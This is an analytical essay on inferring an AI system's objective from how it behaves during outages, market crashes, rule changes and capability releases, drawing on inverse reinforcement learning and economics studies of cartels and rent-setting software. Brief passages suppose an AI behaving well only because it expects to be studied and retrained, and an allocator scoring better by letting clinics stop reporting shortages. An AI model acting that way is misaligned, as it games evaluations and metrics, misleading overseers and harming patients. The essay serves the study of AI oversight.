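Opportunities can have thresholds too. The formula x − x²/2 peaks at x = 1, when the portfolio has doubled, so the quadratic system would turn down free money beyond that point. Observing a system whose best year brought a 30% gain would not reveal this.

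### Differences too small to measure

Even a slight change in the dynamics can satisfy the rank condition, but the condition assumes perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that an investigator with only a finite record of that behaviour can be badly wrong.

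In one example, an agent moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it is in the second. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes next. In a second environment, taking one of the actions in the first state raises the chance of staying there by a small amount, β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet the exact opposite reward, which penalises the agent for being in the second state, explains its behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

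When β is small, it takes many observations to tell opposite rewards apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, λ = 1 and β = 0.01, an agent with the true reward takes the influential action in the first state about 49.8% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward takes it about 50.2% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error requires about 130,000 choices in that state. If β is 0.1, about 1,200 are enough. Mistaking one reward for the other becomes an obvious error in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave the second state. It leaves about 34% of the time with the true reward and about 64% with the opposite reward.

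Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments by an angle θ, which is zero when the rank condition fails. Their limit on how badly a recovered reward can perform elsewhere is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle roughly quadruples that limit. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed one agent north and another east. Stronger wind made the recovered reward more accurate and improved how well it worked under a south wind that neither agent had faced. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment works reasonably well in others close to it. Evidence from small disturbances is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting how a system will respond to another small disturbance.

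Investigators usually have to estimate the dynamics as well as the behaviour, and a small error can make two identical environments look different. Rolland and colleagues give a safeguard. Let ε be a limit on the error in the estimated transition matrix for each action, |A| the number of actions, and γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of the matrix of equations, which measures how far the estimates are from failing the rank condition. The true environments are certain to satisfy the condition if

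σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

In the earlier two-state crisis, "switch" fails half the time. If the failure rate is the only thing the investigator is unsure of, σ is about 0.042, and the guarantee holds if the estimated rate is within about 1.2 percentage points of the truth. If "switch" fails only 5% of the time, σ is about 0.0034, and the estimate has to be within about 0.1 points. Since the number of observations needed grows with 1/ε², the milder crisis requires roughly 150 times as many. The test is cautious, in that an investigator with a rougher estimate may still be right, though without the guarantee, since any failure rate above zero satisfies the rank condition in this example.

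### Evidence about the cases a shock moves

Economists face a similar limit when they study people using an instrument, which is an outside influence that changes who receives a treatment but has no other effect on the outcome. During the Vietnam War, for example, the US draft lottery assigned a random number to each date of birth, and men with low numbers were more likely to serve. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) shows that comparing the later earnings of men with different numbers gives the average effect of service only for men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. The comparison gives no information about the effect on men who would have volunteered anyway, or on men who would have stayed out whatever their number.

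This theorem is about effects, but the same limitation applies to evidence about objectives. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of a trading system, and each copy sells its shares once its losses pass a limit set by the client. A 3% fall in prices triggers only the copies with limits below 3%. Their next purchases may be evidence about the system's objective, but all of them come from the accounts of cautious clients. If the system serves bolder clients differently, records of 3% falls won't show the difference.

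Tests of revealed preference can be weak for a related reason. These tests check whether a set of choices is consistent with maximising any objective at all. A shopper fails, for example, by buying basket A when B was affordable and later buying B when A was cheaper. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power as the probability that random choices would fail it. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that a test has no power if the budgets never cross, which happens when income changes but relative prices don't.

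A cut in the allocator's supply is a change of this kind. It leaves fewer doses to share, but an extra dose for one clinic still means one fewer for another. Even an allocator that divided the doses at random would pass the test in every shortage, as long as it sent out every dose.

Even when budgets cross, the test can miss inconsistent behaviour if they cross far from the choices people actually make. Its power can still look high on Bronars's measure, which uses random choices, because those fall all over the budget while real choices cluster. In an experiment on generosity that Andreoni and colleagues examined, random choices would have failed the test 75% of the time, while only 9% of participants failed. That gap may be weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems.

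### Many small disturbances

Small disturbances may be common, and the evidence from them adds up if they differ in the right ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that inferred a reward from 100 demonstrations and tested it in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was about 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, and about 0.03 when they rotated among ten environments that differed strongly. Rotating among ten environments that were equivalent for this purpose brought no advantage.

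The paper also proves a limit on the error in any new environment. Part of that limit doesn't shrink as demonstrations accumulate, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the observed environments could expose.

A similar limit applies to shocks of different sizes. Imbens and Angrist show that an estimate based on several levels of an instrument is a weighted average of local effects, each for the people whose treatment status changes between one level and the next. If the largest price fall on record is 8%, copies of the trading system that sell only after a larger fall contribute nothing to the average.

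Small disturbances can extend the range of decisions observed if they accumulate. Fifty successive daily losses of 1% leave a portfolio down by 39.5%. If the trading system measures its return from a fixed starting point, this slow decline can present it with the same decisions as a crash. If it resets that starting point each morning, it faces fifty nearly identical and uninformative decisions.

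Disturbances that happen separately may also fail to reveal what the same disturbances would reveal together. For example, N and S are certain to lead to different behavior only when a shortage and a reporting failure happen at the same time.

### What a larger shock costs

A larger shock can expose differences that small ones miss, and it can also make the conclusion less sensitive to errors about the system's beliefs. When the insurance against a 40% loss is offered at $500,000, the quadratic system declines if it puts the chance of the loss at 1%, but at 1.05% it accepts, as the log system does. An observer would need to know the system's forecast almost exactly to tell which kind of system it is. For a 90% loss and a price of $1.8 million, the log system accepts if it puts the chance above about 0.8%, while the quadratic system declines unless it puts the chance at about 1.4% or more.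 The two systems therefore choose differently at any forecast between those figures, and a rougher estimate of the forecast can be enough.

But in a market where a 90% loss is plausible, much else is changing too. Exchanges may halt trading, lenders may demand their money back, and the system's operators may tighten its limits or take over. Any of these can confound the comparison by providing another explanation for the same change in behaviour. If the system buys the insurance at $1.8 million, the reason may be its objective, or a lender may have insisted on the purchase.

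## What must hold for a crisis to count as an experiment?

An experimenter could keep a trading system's lender out of the test. Investigators of a natural crisis can't, so they have to show that outside pressure and other such explanations don't account for what the system did. They can do so only if six conditions hold:

- The system neither caused nor foresaw the event.
- The event reached the system's behaviour by a known route.
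- The system registered the change and could adapt to it.
- Its objective stayed fixed.
- Investigators have something to compare its behaviour with.
- They wrote down what each rival objective predicts before they saw the result.

### Chance without a known lottery

Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, defines a natural experiment by how some units (people, districts or, here, clinics) come to receive a treatment while others don't. The researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment, and doesn't know how probable each possible assignment was. Chance plays a part because the assignment depends on an external event that the units don't directly control. This definition is narrower than the one used so far, since it excludes a government draft lottery if researchers know its probabilities.

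Titiunik argues that the difference between a natural experiment and a randomised one is "not a matter of degree, but of essence", although many researchers describe natural experiments as nearly random. In a randomised experiment, a device such as a shuffled deck of cards assigns the treatment with known probabilities, and the way the device works has nothing to do with how the units would respond. An external event also involves chance, but neither condition is guaranteed. In her example, someone blows a fan at a stack of application forms and accepts the ones that land on the floor. Nobody can predict which forms will fall, but if the stack is in alphabetical order and the top sheets blow away more easily, the accepted group will have too many names from the first half of the alphabet. Since surnames often correlate with ethnicity, the group may differ from the rest in many other ways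 too.

A network failure that disconnects four of the medicine allocator's 10 clinics resembles the fan. The four may be remote clinics at the end of one cable, and remote clinics may also have worse roads or fewer patients. Investigators can't correct for this by reweighting, because they don't know how likely each clinic was to lose its connection. For the same reason, they can't check whether the failure affected clinics fairly. Researchers detected a flaw in the 1970 draft lottery, apparently caused by poorly mixed capsules, only because they knew that every birth date should have had an equal chance.

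### The system neither caused nor foresaw the event

Suppose the allocator decides how often clinics must send data, and its requests overload the network. S counts only reported shortfalls, so a system with that objective can score better by letting clinics stop reporting during a shortage. The failure would then result partly from the objective, and investigators could not treat the deliveries that followed as a response to an outside change. As Titiunik notes, an event only has to be external to the units under study, so a regulator's decision can qualify as well as a natural event.

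Foresight is harder to rule out. *Natural Experiment Policy Evaluation* (Hennessy and Strebulaev, 2015) argues that even a random change of policy doesn't reveal how firms respond to the policy, because firms act on what they expect to happen next. Its example is the rate at which firms may write off equipment against tax. A permanently faster rate makes investment more attractive. But suppose firms are already investing heavily because they expect a very generous rate, and the legislature then passes only a modest improvement. Firms cut investment because the new law disappoints them, and an economist who compares only the change in the law with the response will wrongly conclude that faster write-offs reduce investment. If firms had instead expected slower write-offs, the economist would overestimate how much the same law encourages investment.

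How often policies change also matters. Suppose two tax regimes alternate, with a rate χ of switching from one to the other, and let k be the interest rate plus the rate at which equipment wears out. In Hennessy and Strebulaev's investment model, firms respond to a switch by only

k / (k + 2χ)

of what they would do if the change were unexpected and permanent. If k is 0.15 a year and each regime lasts 10 years on average, so that χ is 0.1, the fraction is 43%. Hennessy and Strebulaev (2020), in *Beyond Random Assignment*, find that the understatement can exceed 50% for several kinds of shock, including unanticipated temporary ones. The 2015 paper shows that responses match the true effect if and only if the expected change in policy is always zero. Firms then act as if the present policy will last forever, even though they know it may not.

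The same problem arises with an allocator that can store doses. Suppose it pursues N, adding up squared shortfalls over several weeks, and expects the supply to fall from 1,000 doses to 400 next week before recovering. It sends each clinic 70 doses this week and stores 300, so that it can send 70 again next week. But the supply falls only to 800, so the allocator has 1,100 doses and sends every clinic the 100 it needs. Deliveries have risen even though supply fell, and someone who didn't know about the forecast might conclude that the allocator withholds medicine in good times.

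The allocator's forecast of how long a crisis will last also matters. With 300 doses in reserve and a weekly supply of 700, it sends each clinic 100 doses if it forecasts a one-week shortage, but 80 if it forecasts a three-week one. A system whose objective covers only the current week sends 100 in either case. A delivery of 100 could therefore reflect an optimistic forecast or a short-sighted objective.

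The critique doesn't apply to an allocator that can't store doses, since its choices this week don't affect its options next week. It matters for trading systems and for agents whose early steps constrain later ones. The identification theorems don't avoid the critique, because they require investigators to know the transition dynamics that the system plans for, including the expected length of a crisis.

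A system may also foresee the investigation. *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2016) models a government that relaxes a pollution limit at random, observes how much firms invest and sets later policy accordingly. A firm in an industry that gains a great deal from polluting might barely respond, because it expects the government to restore the limit after learning how much the industry gains. The firms' response is undistorted by such expectations only if the government can't or won't use the evidence.

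Each firm in this model is too small to influence the result, so none has a reason to change its behavior for observers. But an AI system that is the sole subject of an inquiry may behave as its operators would like if it expects them to study its conduct in an emergency and retrain it. An unplanned event therefore reduces the problem of evaluation awareness but does not remove it.

### The event reached the behaviour by a known route

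The storm that cuts off four clinics' reports may also wash out the road to them. If a lorry can carry only 25 doses to each, the deliveries will match those of a system with objective S, even if the allocator ordered 70. Investigators can avoid this problem by examining the orders instead of the deliveries. Staff may also override the orders, which is a different problem and needs separate treatment.

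Systems built on language models have a further weakness, because a crisis changes the words and images they take in. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) asked models to choose between a safe asset and a risky one after viewing images unrelated to the payoffs. More positive images raised the rate of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated probabilities that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to what the evidence justified.

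A trading system that reads alarming headlines during a crash might likewise take less risk because of their tone. The size of that effect is uncertain, since Zheng tested images rather than text. But the result suggests that simply asking a model what it believed at the time isn't enough, because its reported beliefs may not explain what it did.

### The system registered the change and could adapt

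Equal deliveries are evidence against objective S only if the system knew about the network failure in time to act on it. If a system with objective S doesn't know that four clinics have stopped reporting, it will send 70 doses to every clinic in a 700-dose week, as a system with objective N would. Deliveries will also be equal if the network fails after the week's orders have gone out.

A mistaken belief can also make a system with objective N look as if it has objective S. Suppose the allocator thinks that a silent clinic may have closed. A closed clinic has no patients and so no shortfall. Let p be the probability it gives to a silent clinic being open, a the doses it sends to each reporting clinic, and b the doses it sends to each silent one. It minimises

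6(100 − a)² + 4p(100 − b)²

while sending out all 700 doses, so that 6a + 4b = 700. At the best division, moving a dose from one clinic to another can't lower the expected penalty, which means that 100 − a = p(100 − b). Combining the two equations gives

b = 100 − 300/(4 + 6p)

| Objective and belief | Doses to each reporting clinic | Doses to each silent clinic |
|---|---|---|
| N, certain that silent clinics are open | 70 | 70 |
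| N, open with probability one half | 79 | 57 |
| N, open with probability one in ten | 93 | 35 |
| S, leftover doses divided equally | 100 | 25 |

When p is one in ten, a system with objective N, which counts every patient, sends 35 doses to a silent clinic. That is close to the 25 sent under objective S, which ignores patients whose shortfalls go unreported. As p approaches zero, the two divisions become identical. Patients would suffer equally under either system, but a message confirming that the clinics are open would bring deliveries under N back to 70 and would not change deliveries under S.

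### The objective and the procedure that serves it

The mistaken allocator illustrates a more general difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward paired with a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is almost trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward and follow a fixed list of actions.

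Behaviour therefore only narrows down which pairs of objective and planner are possible. The allocator's deliveries fit a system that pursues N competently, but they also fit one that has no preferences and follows a list. They even fit a system whose objective is to make the shortfalls as large as possible, if its planner always picks the worst action for that objective. This last system would make the same deliveries in every crisis as the one that pursues N competently.

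Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity doesn't justify dismissing the last two explanations, though a scientist would normally reject them as needlessly complicated. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every pair that fits contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so a list with no preferences is about as simple as the simplest pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the perverse system is about as simple as the competent one. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which their preferred answer is the shortest. They also conjecture that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with qualitative arguments.

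More crises would not solve this problem. Observing a system under different dynamics can identify its reward if the investigator already knows how the system plans. If the planning method is also unknown, the behavior observed in a hundred crises could fit the competent system and the perverse one equally well.

Either explanation will do for predicting behaviour unless somebody changes the planner. Fixing a flaw in the competent allocator's planning helps its patients, but "fixing" the perverse allocator's planning makes it harm its patients efficiently. N with a mistaken belief is easier to distinguish from S, because the two can react differently to better information.

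Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions. An obvious assumption about the allocator is that it believes the messages it receives and chooses well based on them. Engineers can look for support for this assumption in evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, such as the system's code and internal activity. They would still have to assume that the allocator plans the same way in an emergency as at other times.

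### The same reward with two kinds of planner

A simulated run on a mutual fund shows how much the planner can matter. In a working paper from the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, gave a fund 50 investors, of whom 30 could either redeem their share for a payment of 1 or stay. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each redemption hurts those who remain. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

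2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if everyone else stays but only 0.72 if the other 29 active investors redeem. In theory, all 30 should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and all should stay when it is above about 0.77. In between, it makes sense to do whatever the others are doing.

The researchers filled the 30 places with two kinds of AI. Q-learning agents are simple programs that learn by trial and error how much each action earns, here over 500,000 rounds. The others were separate calls to DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, each instructed to maximise its return. Both kinds followed the theory at the extremes of θ. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was at or below about 0.558 and all stayed when it was higher. The copies of R1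 split because they formed different expectations about one another despite identical prompts.

The team then added a risk of default. The fund now earned its full return with probability θ, and otherwise investors who stayed got nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved as before. R1's choices barely changed, but the Q-learning agents kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

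This happened because of how the agents learn. Each default cuts an agent's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays, but five defaults in a row would cut the estimate to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems instead, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it rarely discovers its mistake. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones.

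The Q-learning agents' reward was simply the payoff, but someone who saw only the redemptions would probably conclude that their objective penalised risk. A further test might seem to confirm this error. When the researchers let investors recover 0.75 after a default while keeping the average return unchanged, the agents became willing to stay at values of θ about 20 percentage points lower, as risk-averse agents also would.

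*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes the two kinds of AI as pursuing the same goals. That is safe to say of the Q-learning agents, because the researchers programmed their reward. For R1, the only evidence is that the prompt stated the goal. When the researchers removed every mention of funds and investing from the prompt, fewer copies redeemed in the middle range. They suspect that training on human feedback had made R1 cautious about money. If so, its objective may have included more than the return. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a learning rule can imitate a preference than that the two architectures shared an objective.

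Systems with the same objective and planner can also act differently because they have different information. In another version, each copy of R1 received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. At θ = 0.55, all 30 copies reasoned the same way, expecting the others to redeem below some threshold. Because their readings differed, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed.

### The objective stayed fixed

Suppose the company that hosts the allocator has an outage and a backup model takes over. If the silent clinics then get 25 doses each, that may be evidence about the backup's objective, but not the original system's. Retraining during a crisis causes the same problem, and developers often retrain or replace a model in response to new rules and new capabilities. Even the same model may behave differently if the crisis brings out a different persona.

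Behaviour can also drift while the reward stays the same. When Anand and colleagues set θ at 0.80, the Q-learning agents first learned to stay, which was the better choice, but many later drifted back to redeeming, although neither the fund nor their reward had changed. Agents that gave more weight to recent results drifted sooner, while the slowest learners were still staying when the simulation ended. If a shock had fallen between the two phases, an investigator might have blamed it for the change. The condition is easiest to verify if the operators can show that they froze the model before the event and that it wasn't learning from experience.

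### A comparison exists

In the medicine example, investigators can compare silent clinics with reporting ones in the same week. If all 10 fell silent at once, investigators would have no reporting clinics to compare them with. Any division of the doses would then fit S, so equal deliveries would fit both N and S.

One advantage of a natural experiment over ordinary observation is that the external event has a date. Titiunik recommends using the period before it to check whether the affected units already differed from the others. If the four clinics had always received less than the rest, their small deliveries during the failure might have nothing to do with their silence. With only 10 clinics, this check will detect only large differences, so passing it gives weak reassurance. Investigators should also leave out any clinic that could not have lost its connection, such as one that reports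 by satellite, since it had no chance of being in the affected group.

If the groups differ, researchers next need to find out what the event depended on. In the 1990s, Copenhagen gave four of its 15 districts their own local administrations. According to official records, the city chose them to reflect its range of population and social conditions. A researcher who knows this can compare districts that are similar in those respects. For the allocator, a map of the network cables might serve the same purpose, but the argument would still depend on the map including everything relevant, which no test can confirm.

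### The predictions came first

Suppose the silent clinics get 40 doses each. An investigator who favours N can put this number into the formula for b and conclude that the allocator thought they were open with probability one in six. The same method works for any equal delivery above 25 and up to 70. An investigator who may choose the allocator's beliefs after seeing the deliveries can therefore use N to explain almost anything the allocator is likely to do.

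To prevent this, investigators have to write down the system's information and planner along with its objective. For example, they could predict that if the message log shows that the allocator knew the clinics were open, each silent clinic will get 70 doses under N, and the four will average 25 under S. They could also say that neither objective would explain the silent clinics getting more on average than the reporting ones, whatever probability the allocator gave to the silent clinics being open.

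They might also predict what the allocator does before it divides the doses. Under N, it has good reason to find out whether a silent clinic is open, because the answer affects the best division, but under S the answer is of no use to it. If the allocator could easily check and didn't, that would be some evidence for S, even if its deliveries were ambiguous.

### How the four kinds of event score

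Individual events vary, but typical outages, crashes, rule changes and capability releases have different weaknesses.

| Condition | Outage | Market crash | Rule change | Capability release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not caused or foreseen | Good, unless the system overloaded the service | Poor for large traders, whose own sales move prices | Mixed: outsiders decide, but often announce it early | Mixed: developers decide, but often announce it early |
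| Known route | Good if logs show what failed | Poor: trading halts, lenders and staff all intervene | Mixed: operators may rewrite instructions too | Poor: tools, users and competitors change together |
| Change registered, time to adapt | Mixed: missing data can pass unnoticed | Mixed: prices are visible but move fast | Good if someone tells the system | Good if the system knows about the new tool |
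| Objective fixed | Good, unless a backup model takes over | Good if the model is frozen | Poor if developers retrain to comply | Poor if the release replaces the system |
| Comparison | Good if other regions keep working | Poor: most systems face it at once | Good if other countries keep the old rule | Mixed: good if access arrives in stages |
| Predictions written first | Mixed: the type is foreseeable, the date isn't | Mixed: the type is foreseeable, the date isn't | Good if the text appears early | Mixed: the details may stay secret until launch |

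Advance notice of a rule change makes one condition easier to meet and another harder. If a regulator publishes a rule six months before it takes effect, investigators have time to work out how the system would behave under each possible objective. But the system and its operators also have time to prepare, and much of their response may happen before the rule takes effect.

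## What have market crashes shown about trading and pricing algorithms?

A market crash meets few of these conditions, but economists have tried for decades to infer hidden aims from market shocks. Firms rarely disclose why they chose a price or sold a share, but records of prices and sales are plentiful. One of the older versions of the problem is telling whether sellers are competing or acting as a cartel.

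### Shifts and rotations in demand

Competing sellers each maximise their own profit, while a cartel maximises the joint profit of its members. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, asked whether someone who sees only an industry's prices and quantities can tell the two apart. This is difficult because a high price may reflect high costs or a cartel's markup, and outsiders rarely know the costs.

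Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, and the industry sells 40 units at a price of 60. This could happen if many small sellers compete and producing one more unit costs 20 + Q. They expand until the price only just covers that cost, at 40 units. It could also happen if the sellers form a cartel and each unit costs 20. To sell one more unit, the cartel has to lower the price of all the others, so the extra unit adds only 100 − 2Q to revenue. The cartel stops expanding when this falls to 20, which is also at 40 units.

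The table shows what each explanation predicts when demand changes.

| Demand | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q (original) | 40 units at 60 | 40 units at 60 |
| P = 80 − Q (parallel fall) | 30 units at 50 | 30 units at 50 |
| P = 120 − Q (parallel rise) | 50 units at 70 | 50 units at 70 |
| P = 140 − 2Q (rotation) | 40 units at 60 | 30 units at 80 |

In the last row, buyers have become less sensitive to price, perhaps because a substitute has become expensive. The demand line has a new slope but still passes through the old outcome of 40 units at 60. Competing firms have no reason to react, because the 40th unit still costs 60 to make and sells for 60. A cartel would now lose fewer sales by raising its price, so it cuts output to 30 and charges 80.

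Bresnahan covers both explanations with a single equation, which in this example becomes

P = 20 + (b + λd)Q

Here b is the rate at which the cost of an extra unit rises with output, d is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit, and λ measures market power, from 0 for perfect competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. The competitive explanation has b = 1 and λ = 0, and the cartel explanation has b = 0 and λ = 1. When d is 1, the bracket equals 1 in both cases. Parallel shifts never change d, so any number of them would show only the bracket's total value, not how much of it comes from cost and how much from market power. In the rotated market d is 2, so the bracket is 1 for competitors and 2 for a cartel.

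*Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2026) corrects an earlier theorem by Lau and proves that an outside influence that rotates demand is both necessary and sufficient for identifying λ. A severe recession that lowers demand evenly is therefore no better than a mild one for detecting a cartel, just as a deep but fully reported shortage can't distinguish N from S in the medicine allocator. A small event that changes how easily buyers can go elsewhere may be enough to detect the cartel.

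λ is not a pure measure of the sellers' objective, however. In the standard model of n identical firms that each choose their output to maximise their own profit, λ equals 1/n. Two such firms would give a value of 0.5, although neither cares about the other's profit. Investigators need to know how many independent sellers there are before they can treat market power as a sign of a shared aim.

Conduct can also change during the shock. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) examines the car market in 1955, when quantities and quality-adjusted prices moved as if supply had changed. The paper compares a collusive model with a competitive one, keeping the same assumptions about cost and demand throughout. The collusive model fits 1954 and 1956, and the competitive model fits 1955. The shock was apparently a price war among the manufacturers, so it was part of their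 conduct rather than an outside event. It also doesn't show that their objectives changed, because manufacturers that always wanted the most profit over the long run might cooperate one year and fight the next.

### Software that recommends rents

American landlords have used software to set rents since the early 2000s. RealPage, a property-management software company, sells YieldStar and bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), at the end of 2017. Managers reportedly accept the recommended rents 80% to 90% of the time. RealPage says its software estimates how sensitive tenants are to price. But *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the software uses the demand each landlord faces alone, which would maximise that landlord's profit, or the demand all its users face together, which would maximise their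 joint profit.

Calder-Wang and Kim collected annual rents and occupancy rates for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies had adopted the software and when. By 2019, about a quarter of the 37,216 buildings were using it.

The software might also just help landlords notice changes in the market sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim describe how landlords who use it would differ from others in the same market under each explanation.

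| Explanation | In a recession | In a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Faster response to demand | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |
| Joint profit | The same or higher rents, lower occupancy | The same or higher rents, lower occupancy |

The two explanations predict nearly the same observations in a recovery but different ones in a recession, and the sample included the severe recession that began in 2008. In 2009, adopters' rents were about 3.7% lower than those of comparable buildings without the software. In 2015, during the recovery, they were about 2.7% higher. The recession discounts were also larger in cities where unemployment rose more.

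The recession is good evidence that adopters cut rents faster, but only suggestive evidence that they filled more apartments by doing so. In 2015, adopters' occupancy was about 0.7 percentage points lower than that of other landlords, as both explanations predict. In 2009 it was about 0.4 points higher, but the standard error was just as large, so there may have been no gain. Calder-Wang and Kim also ran a version of the analysis designed to address the possibility that landlords adopted the software because of local conditions. It gave a rent gap of about 16% in 2009 and slightly lower occupancy among adopters, though the occupancy figure was again too imprecise to mean much.

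The 2009 crash is also poor evidence against joint profit as the software's objective. Software can respond quickly to the market and coordinate its users at the same time, and only about 6% of the buildings had it in 2009. A group that small has little power to raise rents, whatever the software's objective. For Seattle, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that quick responses lowered adopters' rents considerably in 2009 and that coordination barely affected them that year but had a much larger effect in 2019.

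### Testing own profit against joint profit

Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked for evidence outside the recession, first by comparing neighbourhoods in the same city. If the software only speeds up responses, adopters' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more of the neighbourhood adopts it. If it maximises landlords' joint profit, rents should rise and occupancy should fall, because tenants have fewer independent landlords to turn to. Going from no use of YieldStar to universal use in a census tract was associated with rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4.0 percentage points lower in YieldStar buildings. For LRO buildings, the same change in LRO use was associated with rents about 7% higher and occupancy 5.6 points lower. Higher running costs in the same neighbourhoods could also produce this pattern, since landlords would charge more and accept more vacancies.

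The next test deals with costs in four steps:

1. Estimate demand from tenants' choices in ten cities. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its demand. If all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose about 1.3%.
2. Calculate the markup that each building would charge under own-profit maximisation, and the markup it would charge if it also counted the profits of everyone using the same software.
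3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent, which gives the cost that the building must have had if that hypothesis is correct.
4. Check whether these implied costs are related to things that ought to affect markups but not costs, such as how closely nearby buildings resemble this one in age, size of apartment and quality.

Under the correct hypothesis, the unexplained part of a building's cost should be unrelated to how similar its rivals are. A close rival serves the same purpose as the rotation in Bresnahan's argument, because it changes how many tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent but not the building's running costs.

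In the years before RealPage bought LRO, joint-profit pricing fitted the data better among users of the same program. The test statistics for LRO and RealPage are 2.67 and 2.93 in the paper's text, but 2.21 and 2.82 in its results table. All four exceed the usual threshold of 1.96. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. It was also inconclusive for 2018 and 2019, when RealPage owned both programs but apparently still ran them separately. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint-profit pricing added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019, or roughly 1.4% of the average rent in the ten cities.

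Even if rents were at the level that maximises joint profit, the software may not have had that objective. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways such rents could arise. Programmers might have written joint profit into the code, or learning algorithms might have settled on high prices on their own. The software might also maximise each landlord's own profit but use a demand model that ignores rivals' reactions, or one that underestimates, because of a common statistical error, how many tenants leave when rents rise. An own-profit objective with a particular mistake in the planner gives the same rents as a joint-profit objective with no mistake, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code and don't claim to know which explanation is correct.

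Another possible explanation is that landlords have better information. RealPage pools data from its customers, which can change prices even when every landlord acts alone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) calculates the full range of costs that could account for the observed rents if landlords shared information of any kind without colluding. If the costs fall outside that range, the rents must depend on something more, such as the threat that other landlords will retaliate later against anyone who undercuts them. The paper is a preliminary draft, but its method is attractive because investigators don't need to know what information the landlords had.

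An article from PYMNTS that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argues that landlords have little to gain by coordinating when their buildings are nearly full, because they can't take in many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. This could explain why the estimated markup is so small. The article also notes that a landlord may leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better offer. A program that made landlords more patient could therefore raise rents and lower occupancy without taking other landlords' profits into account.

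### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, hedge funds that used quantitative rules to buy some shares and bet against others suffered unprecedented losses. Outsiders could not see what the funds held or traded, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim, in studying rents, could at least see what each building charged. The funds might have been selling because their models now favoured different shares, or because they needed to reduce their borrowing regardless of what their models predicted.

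Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used simulations. They had first tested whether one long/short strategy of the type quantitative funds might use would have suffered similar swings that week. They later simulated the returns of portfolios built from five standard measures of value. The results suggested that funds had begun to unwind such positions in July and continued until the end of the year.

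They also used records of individual transactions to simulate a simple market-making strategy, which buys what others are eager to sell, sells what they are eager to buy, and profits if prices then return to normal. The strategy lost heavily in the week of August 6 but made money before and after it. This would be expected if funds were selling similar portfolios to cut their debts and the firms that usually absorb such sales had cut back. A temporary disruption would be harder to explain if the sellers had been acting on lasting bad news about the companies.

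Khandani and Lo identified a small unwind between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on August 1, and a longer one from the opening of trading on August 6 until 1 p.m., both beginning with sales of financial shares. They infer that market makers withdrew capital from August 8. They rightly call these explanations conjectures, because a simulated portfolio that loses money at the right moments is evidence only that it resembles the real portfolios, which they could not see.

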